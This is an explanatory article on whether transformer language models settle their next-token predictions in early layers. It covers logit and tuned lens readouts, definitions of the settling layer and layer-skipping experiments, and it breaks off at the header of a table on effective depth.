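# Does training push transformers to settle their answers in early layers?

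## What it means for a transformer to settle an answer early

Almost all of today's large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network made of a fixed stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers produced by the layer below, and the model's prediction comes out at the top. Researchers can also inspect the numbers partway up, where they often find the final prediction already in place. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026), which compares language models with human reading times, describes how some predictions within one model hold from the first layers on, while others change until the last.

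One proposed explanation is that training favours networks that finish early. Testing this takes care because "finish early" can mean several things, and evidence for one is easy to mistake for evidence for another.

### From a token to a prediction

Models such as GPT, Llama and Qwen are decoder-only transformers, which produce text one token at a time. A token is a word, word fragment or punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token comes from that distribution.

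A transformer first looks up each input token in an embedding matrix, which holds one vector (a list of numbers) for each vocabulary item, and replaces the token with its vector. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2, the vocabulary has 50,257 items and each vector has 1,600 numbers, according to nostalgebraist's 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*. The model also has to encode each token's position in the text, and designs differ in how they do that.

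This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its update. Write $h_l$ for the stream after $l$ layers and $g_l$ for what the next layer computes from it. Then

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + g_l(h_l)$$

and that is the whole skeleton of the architecture. The number of layers varies a good deal: Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, give a range from 12 to 96 or more.

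Each layer (the literature also says "block") has two parts, which act in turn. Attention forms a weighted sum of information from the current position and all earlier ones, with weights that depend on how well their vectors match. An MLP, a small feedforward network, then transforms each position separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write this out for the design that Llama and Qwen models use. In the notation above, it becomes

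$$a_l = \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h_l)), \quad m_l = \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(h_l + a_l)), \quad g_l(h_l) = a_l + m_l$$

where Norm rescales a vector to a standard size. The notation hides one dependence: attention also draws on the streams at earlier positions. In "The capital of France is", the vector at "is" starts out with no trace of France, and only attention can bring that information over.

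After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary token. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

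Layers only add to the stream, so $h_{20}$ has the same number of dimensions as $h_{32}$, and a researcher can apply the final normalisation and unembedding to it too. This method, called the logit lens, produces a valid probability distribution, but it takes experiments to find out whether that distribution means anything.

### What training scores

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers in all these matrices, until its predictions fit a large body of text. The measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss: for each token, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.105, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2026), in *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models*, write the loss for a text of $T$ tokens as

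$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

with $\theta$ for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it.

Gradient descent lowers the loss. It computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight in every layer, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. It repeats this many times on fresh text. The gradient acts on the correct token. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) points out that the other tokens lose probability only implicitly, because the softmax makes all the probabilities sum to one.

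Most training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if the loss keeps pushing it away from zero. This is close to penalising the sum of the squared weights. Developers also save checkpoints, copies of the weights from partway through training, which let researchers watch a pattern form instead of guessing its history from the finished model. Some developers publish their checkpoints, and *Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses those of two open models, SmolLM3-3B and OLMo3-7B. In the SmolLM3 series, the amount of training text roughly triples from one checkpoint to the next.

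The loss formula uses only the probability computed after the last layer. It has no term for $h_{20}$ or for how many layers did anything useful, so it does not directly penalize using more layers. Settling an answer early also saves no computation. Rauba and colleagues write that "each token receives exactly L block applications", where $L$ is the number of layers, so an obvious comma goes through as many layers as the answer to a hard sum.

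Unlike a standard transformer, a depth-recurrent transformer applies the same block over and over and can save computation by stopping after fewer loops. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) examines one in which the median token has converged by the sixth loop, while about 10 per cent of tokens are still changing at the average depth used in training.

This reasoning suggests that a network would use all its layers. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) took that view, arguing that default training does not encourage deep learning models to predict their output early and that they spread their computation across all layers. The paper therefore changed the training to make text generation faster. Weight decay does not obviously help to explain early answers either, because it penalises the size of weights, not the depth at which they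 act. *interpreting GPT* argues that weight decay spreads work out. One change of size 1 has a squared size of 1, but two changes of size ½ have squared sizes that add up to only ½, so many small steps incur a smaller penalty than one big one. The argument is rough, because weights are not the same thing as changes to the stream, but it does suggest why a prediction might improve gradually through the layers, with a recognisable version appearing in the middle.

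### Dating a prediction

To say when a prediction settles, one has to compare the distribution at some layer with the one at the top. The crudest comparison asks whether the two have the same top token. A finer one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

which is zero when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as $Q$ gives too little probability to what $P$ considers likely. Suppose the final layer gives "Paris" 0.80, "Lyon" 0.15 and everything else 0.05, while an intermediate layer gives 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Treating "everything else" as one outcome, the divergence is

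$$0.80 \ln\tfrac{0.80}{0.50} + 0.15 \ln\tfrac{0.15}{0.30} + 0.05 \ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.20} \approx 0.376 - 0.104 - 0.069 \approx 0.20$$

in units called nats. Swap the two distributions and the answer is 0.25, so KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, and it matters which distribution comes first. Note also that "Paris" is on top in both. By the crude comparison nothing happens between these two layers, although the model's confidence rises a lot. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), a study of protein language models, reports both measures for this reason.

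Most work on the question nonetheless needs a single number per token, and the usual choice is the settling layer: the first layer from which a stated readout agrees with the final prediction at every later layer. In the formula of Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*,

$$\ell^* = \min\{\ell : \hat{v}^{(\ell')} = \hat{v}^{(\text{final})} \text{ for all } \ell' \ge \ell\}$$

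where $\hat{v}^{(\ell)}$ is the top token at layer $\ell$. The standard of comparison is the model's own output, so a wrong answer has a settling layer just as a right one does.

The condition "for all" matters because a token can take the lead early, lose it, and regain it later. Elhoushi and colleagues followed Llama 1 7B through a coding prompt and found one position where "range" was the top token as early as layer 7, was displaced between layers 22 and 26, and then returned for good. Its first appearance and its settling layer are more than fifteen layers apart. An early match with the final answer can also be chance. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) reports that after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75 per cent of top tokens come from the ten most frequent tokens in English text, and that later layers overturn almost 80 per cent of those.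 If the final prediction is "the", a first-appearance rule could date it to layer 1 because of a guess that the model makes nearly everywhere.

The bigger difficulty is the phrase "a stated readout", because different readouts give very different settling layers for the same model. With the logit lens, Hu finds mostly late settling in six open models. The share of tokens that settle in the top quarter of the layers runs from 33 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B to 85 per cent in gpt-oss-20B. The Llama figure may be too low, because in one 2,048-token run the model fell into a loop and used only 45 distinct tokens, and repeated text may well settle earlier than ordinary text. Gu and colleagues fed the 32-layer OLMo3-7B the words "A review of Boulter's performance in The", which it continues with "Guardian", and compared three readouts at every fourth layer.

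| Readout | What it does with the intermediate vector | First of these layers to give "Guardian" | Average share of layers settled, all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Applies the final normalisation and unembedding directly | 24 | 0.11 |
| Jacobian lens | First applies one fixed map per layer, averaged over many prompts | 20 | 0.09 |
| LexFrame[1] | Sends the vector through the model's own remaining layers, with restricted attention | 16 | 0.81 |

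The last column counts back from the top of the stack, so by the logit lens a typical OLMo3 prediction settles in roughly the last ninth of the layers. By LexFrame[1], it settles before a fifth of them are done. But LexFrame[1] runs the vector through the later layers, so it performs much of the computation whose necessity is in question. Its earlier figure is therefore not necessarily the true one, and it does not show that the model has finished by then. If the restriction on attention were lifted, the readout would be the rest of the model, which by definition agrees with the final output at every layer for every token.

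Conversely, a readout that is too weak can make an answer appear to settle later than it does. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) shows a passage on which the logit lens gives nothing intelligible for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. The tuned lens, which trains a small correction for each layer, gives sensible predictions much earlier. So when the logit lens shows an answer settling late, the model may have had no answer before then, or it may have had one in a form the unembedding cannot use. A settling layer is therefore defined only with respect to a particular readout.

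### Readable, dispensable, rewarded

If a 32-layer model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the claim that it settles the answer by layer 20 could mean that the answer is readable there, so that a specified readout gives "Paris" at layer 20 and at every later layer. It could also mean that layers 21 to 32 are dispensable, so that one could delete them, connect layer 20 directly to the final normalisation and unembedding, and still get "Paris". Or it could mean that training rewarded the model for finishing by layer 20, in preference to equally accurate ways of finishing later.

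An answer can be readable at a layer even if the model still needs the later layers to produce it. Suppose the readout includes a map that a researcher trained for layer 20. The map may do a translation that layers 21 to 32 do in the intact model, and without either of them the unembedding receives a vector it cannot use. The plain logit lens has no such map, and Elhoushi and colleagues note that applying it at a layer is equivalent to skipping all the remaining layers. If it gives the model's final top token at layer 20, skipping layers 21 to 32 therefore leaves the top token at this position unchanged. But the probability of "Paris" might be 0.4 at layer 20 and different at the final layer, which matters if the model samples its output instead of taking the top token. Later tokens also attend to this position in layers 21 to 32, so cutting those layers here can change the rest of the sentence.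 The model also uses the same layers for every other prompt.

Csordás and colleagues ran maths problems through Llama 3.1 70B and skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the second half of the stack had little effect on what the layers above it computed, but it affected the model's output predictions about as much as skipping an early layer did. These second-half layers seem to make separate small corrections to the answer, which the output needs but later layers do not build on.

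Even if a model can do without its later layers on a prompt, it does not follow that training rewarded it for settling early. Suppose that in version A of the imaginary model, layers 21 to 32 contribute nothing on this prompt, while version B builds up the answer gradually and needs all 32 layers. If both give "Paris" a probability of 0.9, both have a loss of 0.105, so the loss on this prompt favours neither version. If the trained model resembles A, the prompt may be easy and the upper layers may exist for harder ones, or networks like A may be more common among those that fit the text. To show that training favoured A, one would need to observe gradient descent producing A when B was equally available, or change something in the training and see the settling layer move in response.

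*Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors* (2026) compares the ordinary Llama 3.2 1B with a version fine-tuned with extra next-token losses at shallow layers, which directly reward early prediction. When each layer is read through a learned linear map, the fine-tuned version predicts the next token more accurately from every intermediate layer, by up to 22 percentage points, while the ordinary one does as well or better at the final layer. So ordinary training leaves the next token much less readable from intermediate layers than it could be. This counts against any strong pressure to settle answers early, though a weak one could still exist and be outweighed by other demands on the same weights.

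A speed prior gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. Of the three claims about the imaginary model, only the one about reward could make its training an example of a speed prior.

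## Reading predictions out of intermediate layers

The first evidence that transformers hold readable answers partway up came from GPT-2, through the logit lens that nostalgebraist described in *interpreting GPT*. With $W_U$ for the unembedding, the distribution that it reads at layer $l$ is

$$p_l = \text{softmax}(W_U \,\text{Norm}(h_l))$$

The method needs no training, so it works on any transformer whose weights are available. Belrose and colleagues spell out what it ignores. In a model with $L$ layers,

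$$h_L = h_l + \sum_{k=l}^{L-1} g_k(h_k)$$

and the logit lens amounts to replacing the whole sum with zero. Its distribution matches the final one where the missing updates would have left the relative scores much as they were.

### What GPT-2 showed

nostalgebraist ran the lens over the 48-layer GPT-2 as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense. Then came guesses that were wrong but of a sensible kind: after "GPT-3, an", where the abstract continues with "autoregressive", intermediate layers gave "enormous" and "massive". Given the fragment "aut", the model went through "oreceptor" before it arrived at "oregressive". By the middle layers the token that would finally win usually ranked near the top of the vocabulary, even where another token still led, and the KL divergence from the final distribution shrank smoothly with depth.

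One test prompt went differently: it used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to the last word, which the model had to supply. GPT-2 predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the very last layers. This surprised nostalgebraist, since the answer was in the prompt and a simple rule (if the text is repeating, keep repeating) would have produced it. At the position where "plasma" first occurred, the word stayed unusually high in the readout through the later layers, so the last layers may have used attention to copy it from there. In another prompt, which repeated itself over and over, only the upper half of the network picked up the pattern. Evidently, a prediction can emerge in late layers even when it isn't hard in any ordinary sense.

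The name "lens" was itself a caveat. nostalgebraist expected the stream to hold other information that scores over tokens would not reveal.

### The tuned lens

The logit lens works much better on GPT-2 than on several later models. In 2021, nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from the GPT-Neo family, and Belrose and colleagues had similar trouble with BLOOM and OPT 125M. In those two models, the lens's top token in more than half the layers was often the input token itself, which is hardly ever a plausible continuation.

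Even a sensible-looking readout can be biased. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the probability that each vocabulary item received over a large body of text, once for the lens and once for the final layer, and taking the KL divergence between the two averages. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 or 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits, even though the models differ greatly in ability. With a bias as large as GPT-Neo's, some tokens look improbable in the middle layers on every prompt, so a researcher can't learn anything about a particular prompt from their later rise.

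There are two causes, and the tuned lens has a correction for each. The updates from the later layers do not average out to zero, so dropping them removes a constant that the unembedding expects. The tuned lens adds a learned vector $b_l$ to replace it. The format of the stream also drifts from layer to layer, and a few dimensions with very large values appear at some layers and not at others. A learned matrix $A_l$ translates the format of layer $l$ into that of the final layer. Together they give

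$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

with a separate $A_l$ and $b_l$ for each layer. The model itself stays frozen, and training adjusts only these maps, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_l(h_l))\big]$$

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's own final distribution, so if the model outputs "Lyon" when the correct answer is "Paris", the lens does best by predicting "Lyon" too. Training therefore doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks. Each map starts as the identity, so before training the tuned lens is identical to the logit lens. Training for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each is enough.

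The tuned lens had much lower bias than the logit lens, and its predictions had lower perplexity (they gave more probability to the actual next token) across the models tested. A map trained for one layer also worked fairly well on neighbouring layers, which fits the idea that the format changes gradually.

A trained map could still be relying on information in the vector that the model doesn't use. To check, the researchers searched layer 18 of Pythia 410M for the directions in the residual stream whose removal most changed the tuned lens's output. They then removed the same directions from the running model. The effects on the lens and the model had a Spearman correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model. So the lens draws on information that the later layers use, but this doesn't show that the model has already turned that information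 into an answer.

The choice of lens can reverse a finding. On eleven multiple-choice tasks, Belrose and colleagues compared each question's settling layer in Pythia 12B with the training step after which the model's answer stopped changing. With the tuned lens, questions the model learned later in training also tended to settle in later layers on every task, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. On one task, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens but −0.34 with the logit lens.

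### Guesses that later layers revise

Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to four models, from GPT2-XL to Llama3-8B, and found that most early predictions do not last, so the lens does not show transformers settling early in general. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens dominate the readout after the first layer but make up only about a third of the final predictions. The top token at layer 1 is rarely from outside the thousand most common, and when it is, later layers almost always replace it.

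The number of layers spent revising a prediction depends on the kind of word. Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B both have 32 layers. When their final prediction is a determiner such as "the", it first becomes the top-ranked token at around layer 5 on average. Nouns, verbs and adjectives first reach that rank nearer layer 20. One-token factual answers first appear at about layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B. For three-token answers, the first token appears at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12, presumably because later tokens are easier to predict given the earlier ones, as with "York" after "New". A token can rank first and then drop before the prediction settles, so these layers can be earlier than the settling layers. However, the paper reports a similar pattern for the last time a token crossed each rank threshold.

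On multiple-choice questions, models seem to identify the valid options by the middle layers, before choosing one. The valid options rise to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the layers, and their order changes after that. Gupta and colleagues tested this without a lens by copying the vector from a sentiment question into the model while it was answering a question with options A to D. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter. At later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative", as the sentiment question required. In three of the four models, the switch happened about where the tuned lens had placed it, but in Llama3-8B the lens placed it too late.

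In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) reads predictions out of all 12 layers of GPT-2 small on 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text and scores each one against the word that actually came next.

| Layers completed | Correct by logit lens (%) | Correct by tuned lens (%) | First correct here, tuned lens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 0.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 9.7 | 1.2 |
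| 3 | 3.9 | 10.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 11.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 16.2 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 10.8 | 19.0 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 17.0 | 24.6 | 5.9 |
| 9 | 22.7 | 29.7 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 29.5 | 34.9 | 5.9 |
| 11 | 34.4 | 37.3 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 3.0 |

Halfway through GPT-2 small's layers, the tuned lens predicts 16.2 per cent of tokens correctly and the logit lens 8.6 per cent, compared with 39 per cent at the final layer. With either lens, most of the improvement comes in the second half. Layers 8 to 10 each add about five points by the tuned lens. These averages cover very different cases. After "Abraham", the word "Lincoln" is the top prediction from the first layer on, whereas in a prompt about the speed of light, "second" becomes the top prediction only at the last layer.

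These figures show when predictions become correct, not when they settle. The last column adds up to 47 per cent, so for about 8 per cent of tokens the right word was the top prediction at some layer but not at the last. Some of those early hits must be luck, but luck does not explain what Belrose and colleagues found when they gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts whose worked examples had wrong labels. Accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last, as if the later layers had started using the wrong labels. *Overthinking the Truth*, by Halawi and colleagues, had already found the same pattern in other models with the logit lens.

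### Rare tokens settle later

Determiners are both frequent and easy to predict, so comparing kinds of word cannot show which property makes them settle early. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) held the task fixed and varied only the frequency of the tokens. The model gets a sequence such as A B C D, then some other tokens, then A B C, and has to produce D. They tested five Pythia models with tokens from four frequency bands. All but the smallest model got at least 92.9 per cent right in every band, so rare tokens were not much harder to copy.

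They still converged later in all five models and under both lenses. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the gap between the rarest and most common bands was about seven layers under the logit lens and five under the tuned lens. The two lenses gave the same gap in the 410-million-parameter model, and the tuned lens gave a larger one in the 1-billion-parameter model. A format mismatch could therefore explain part of the delay in some models, but probably not all of it. The team trained its tuned lenses on random tokens, which may have made them less accurate on the copying task.

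Other results from Bayat Makou and colleagues make it doubtful that rare tokens need more computation. When they replaced the vector from a common-token prompt with one from a rare-token prompt, or the reverse, the four larger models produced the transplanted vector's token at least 95 per cent of the time. They found no reliable evidence that the models handle the frequency bands by different mechanisms. A rare token may instead start with a lower score and need a larger increase to overtake the higher-scoring tokens. This could also explain "Plasma" in GPT-2.

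### Two criteria, two settling layers

The settling layer also depends on what counts as agreement with the final output. Suppose a six-layer model with a vocabulary of three tokens completes "The capital of France is", and a readout gives the probabilities below. The last column is the KL divergence $D(p_{\text{final}} \,\|\, p_l)$ in nats.

| Layer | "Paris" | "Lyon" | "the" | Top token | KL divergence |
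|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | "the" | 1.46 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 | "Paris" | 0.57 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | "Lyon" | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.15 | "Paris" | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | "Paris" | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | "Paris" | 0 |

"Paris" first leads at layer 2, "Lyon" displaces it at layer 3, and "Paris" leads again from layer 4 onward. The settling layer is therefore 4 if we measure it by top-token agreement. If we instead require the divergence to stay below 0.2 nats, the settling layer is 5, because the divergence is 0.37 at layer 4 and 0.12 at layer 5. With a threshold of 0.1 nats, it would be 6, and the same model on the same prompt would not count as settling early.

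Top-token agreement is sometimes stricter than the KL criterion. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 at the second-to-last layer and 0.51 and 0.49 at the last, the KL divergence is under 0.001, but the top token has changed. Near-ties like this make settling layers later under top-token agreement, even though the distribution has barely changed.

The same change in the input can also have different effects on when the correct token first ranks highest and when the prediction becomes final. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) used the logit lens to measure both on questions whose answer was in one of several documents. Moving that document to the middle of a long prompt had little effect on when the correct token first ranked highest, but the prediction then took many more layers to become final.

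### What a readout can miss or add

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) measures how much the logit lens misses because of format when it reads the parts of a transformer that write to the middle of the stack. Decoding these parts through the raw unembedding gave an accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08, and one learned linear map raised it to between 0.30 and 0.36. In a prompt built on "the best of times", which the model completes with "worst", the logit lens showed the relevant units only at layers 9 to 11, while the learned map showed a unit at layer 3 already promoting "worst".

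This makes it hard to compare models by the logit lens alone. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) tested two models that take speech as input. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, the final output token was among the lens's top three about 40 per cent of the time. In Kimi-Audio, it never reached the top three before layer 19, but this could reflect a difference in the format of the intermediate layers rather than later predictions.

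The middle layers may also be busy with something other than the next token. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, multiplies the intermediate vector by

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

before the usual readout. This matrix describes how a small change to the stream at position $t$ would alter the final-layer vectors at that position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, and the readout in the middle layers included "thoughts", "halfway" and "done", none of which was the next token. Only in the last few layers did it flip to the number about to come out. Since the average takes in later positions, the lens favours words the model might use at some point over the word due now, although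 the paper reports similar results from a version limited to the present position. If the finding generalises, a next-token readout at the middle of the stack partly measures how well one can predict the answer from material that the model has not yet turned into one. *PatchLens* (2026) warns of a related blind spot: information that the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

A trained readout can err the other way, by supplying a step that the model takes only later. If the vector at layer 10 represents "France" but nothing yet about its capital, a learned map could send the direction for "France" straight to the score for "Paris". A tuned lens can do this only to a limited extent, because it applies the same affine map to every prompt and would also raise the score for "Paris" when the question was about French currency. More flexible probes are less constrained, and Kongmanee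 notes that high probe accuracy is often too easy to achieve when the vectors have many dimensions. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026), which uses both tuned lenses and linear probes, treats them as measures of the information available at a layer and draws no conclusion about which computation the model's output depends on. Its probes were also fragile, with one scoring between 0.77 and 0.83 on vectors from its training prompt but between 0.16 and 0.73 after the researchers adapted the prompt.

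Frequent tokens are hard to interpret in any readout meant to match the final output. If a vector held no information about the next token, a tuned lens could do no better than output the model's average distribution, which would put a common token on top. Gupta and colleagues tested whether training the lens had caused "the" to appear in early layers. They cut the weight of "the" in the loss by a factor of 1,000 and retrained the lens, and "the" still came up very often there. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominate the early layers instead, which they attribute to its failure to decode those layers. The retraining result makes a simple training bias unlikely, but it leaves open whether the model in any sense predicts "the" at layer 1, or whether the vector there is so uninformative that "the" is the best guess anyone could make from it.

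The same problem can make a new method look better than it is. The LessWrong post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that a Jacobian lens fitted to GPT-2 scored well on one metric, even though it produced only nine different top tokens across 60 prompts and its top five tokens were all filler, such as commas and spaces.

Even a perfect readout of a finished model would not show what training rewarded. *interpreting GPT* describes a hypothetical model that performs the same computation as GPT-2, except that each layer first rotates the incoming vector in some arbitrary way. The rotations preserve all the information, and the model's outputs and loss are unchanged. The logit lens would return gibberish from the middle layers, but a tuned lens could learn to undo the rotations and recover much the same trajectory as in the original. So the loss does not depend on whether the unembedding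 can read the middle layers. nostalgebraist attributes the shared format in the real GPT-2 mainly to the residual connections, because a layer that only adds to the stream leaves it in the same format unless something pushes it to change, and weight decay discourages large changes. If that is right, the logit lens can read GPT-2's predictions halfway up largely because of how transformers are built.

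## Removing and skipping layers in trained models

A readout can show that an answer is present at some layer, but not whether the layers above it still matter. Researchers test this by removing layers. The residual stream makes removal easy because a layer can still read from it when the layer below is missing.

Early results suggested that language models had many layers to spare, as deletion experiments had suggested for image networks years earlier. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) removed whole layers amounting to about a quarter of a model's parameters and kept about 90 per cent of its benchmark performance. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) used a little fine-tuning to repair the join after removing layers, and could remove up to about half the layers of Llama-2-70B before its score collapsed on MMLU, a multiple-choice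 test of general knowledge. But in the same study, removing any layers at all hurt performance on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems.

### How to measure the effect of a skipped layer

Csordás and colleagues run each prompt through the model twice. The first time, they record the stream at every layer. The second time, they skip layer $s$ by passing its input straight through, so that $\bar{h}_{s+1} = \bar{h}_s$ (the bar marks the second run), and let the layers above compute as usual. For each later layer $l$, they then compare its update in the two runs:

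$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1} - h_l\|}$$

Suppose a later layer normally adds the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, but adds (3, 1) after the skip. The difference has length 3, so the relative change is 0.6. A value of 0 would mean that the later layer did not depend on the skipped one. The researchers also measure how much the output probabilities change. They keep the largest value over all positions and prompts, because some late layers might matter only rarely, when a problem needs them. This makes a low value more convincing, although most of the experiments use only ten GSM8K problems.

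What a layer computes at one position can also affect later positions through attention. To isolate this effect, the researchers skip the layer at a chosen position and all earlier ones, then measure changes only at later positions. Any change there must come from something that later tokens would have used.

### The weak second half of Llama 3.1

As the first section described, skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B changes the current prediction but has little effect on what the layers above compute. Skipping a second-half layer at earlier positions changes almost nothing at later positions, except for a few layers at the top.

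Several other measurements change at about the same place, in the middle of the stack. The size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream is fairly steady in the first half, then drops sharply, especially for attention, before rising again in the last few layers. Csordás and colleagues also measure the cosine similarity between each update and the stream it is added to. A positive value suggests that the layer strengthens what is already there, a negative value that it erases something, and a value near zero that it writes something new. The similarity is negative in much of the first half and turns positive in the middle. The logit lens predictions also begin to approach the final distribution at around this point. The researchers conclude that the first half gathers information and builds on it, while the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities for the current token.

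Part of this pattern would arise even if training put no pressure on the model to finish its main work early. Each layer normalises its input, so before training all the updates have the same expected size, while the residual stream they are added to keeps growing. If updates of length 1 point in unrelated directions, the stream has a length of about $\sqrt{l}$ after $l$ of them, so the next update is about $1/\sqrt{l}$ times as long as the stream. That ratio is a half after 4 layers and an eighth after 64. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but weight decay discourages this. This mechanism would produce a gradual decline, so it can't by itself explain a sharp drop in the middle.

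*From Words to Amino Acids* applied the same skipping test to protein models and again found that late layers had little effect on later computation. In the models that do not generate from left to right, some early layers also had little effect.

### Harder problems and deeper models

If the late layers were a reserve for difficult problems, harder problems should make more use of them. To test this, Csordás and colleagues compute a depth score,

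$$d = \frac{\sum_l l \, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

where $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens. A four-layer model whose layers have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1 gets a depth score of 2, and one whose layers all have equal effects gets 2.5. The researchers used maths problems graded by difficulty and questions that chain together a known number of facts, with 20 examples at each level. The depth score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

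Another experiment erased a token's information by replacing the residual stream at that token, after one layer, with an average vector, and checked whether the answer changed. A model that worked through a multi-step calculation in order would need the later numbers until deeper layers, since it could use them only once it had the earlier results. In Llama, all the numbers mattered about equally until the middle of the stack, and hardly at all after that. The model seems to process the whole calculation together, at a depth that does not depend on the calculation's length.

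This is evidence against the idea that a transformer uses fewer layers for easy problems than for hard ones. But it concerns information that later tokens use, so it is compatible with the readouts in which "the" reaches the top of the ranking many layers before a noun does.

To see what extra layers are for, the researchers compared two independently trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the larger model appears to stretch a similar computation over more layers, in smaller steps. If it had repeated the smaller model's computation and then done something new, its upper layers should have been hard to predict. The result is evidence against a strong pressure to finish in as few layers as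 possible, because the larger model has more capacity in each layer and could presumably have finished sooner. But the researchers tested only one pair of models, and they want the result checked on others.

The smaller steps do seem to improve performance. Csordás and colleagues found that deeper models scored better on benchmarks in a comparison of 132 open base models, even after controlling for width.

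There are exceptions to the fixed-depth pattern. In Qwen 3 32B, early layers seem to work independently, and the model starts to combine information across tokens only at around layer 40. Small models trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps. They used more of their depth on the answers when the loss covered only the answers, not the questions, perhaps because predicting unpredictable question text takes up capacity. The effect was strongest in MoEUT, an architecture that reuses the same layers repeatedly. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on the same kind of arithmetic made little difference. The evidence from the small models is thin, since it comes from inspecting four examples by eye, but it suggests that fixed depth may come from pretraining on ordinary text and may not be common to all transformers.

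### Measures of effective depth disagree

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, tried to put numbers on the change from building to refining. They call the layer where it happens the effective depth, and they locate it in three ways:

- by cosine similarity, it is where the average similarity between the updates and the stream turns from negative to positive;
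- by logit-lens divergence, it is where the KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum;
- by logit-lens overlap, it is where the share of the final top five tokens that are also in the lens's top five first exceeds 0.3.

They tested four sizes of Qwen-2.5, each in a base version, an instruction-tuned version and a long-reasoning version. The long-reasoning models are the DeepSeek-R1-Distill series, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. The table gives the effective depth on GSM8K as a share of the whole stack, with the base model first and the long-reasoning model second. (For the two smaller sizes, the base is a version of Qwen-2.5 specialised in maths.)

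| Size | Layers | Cosine similarity | Logit-lens divergence | Logit-lens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
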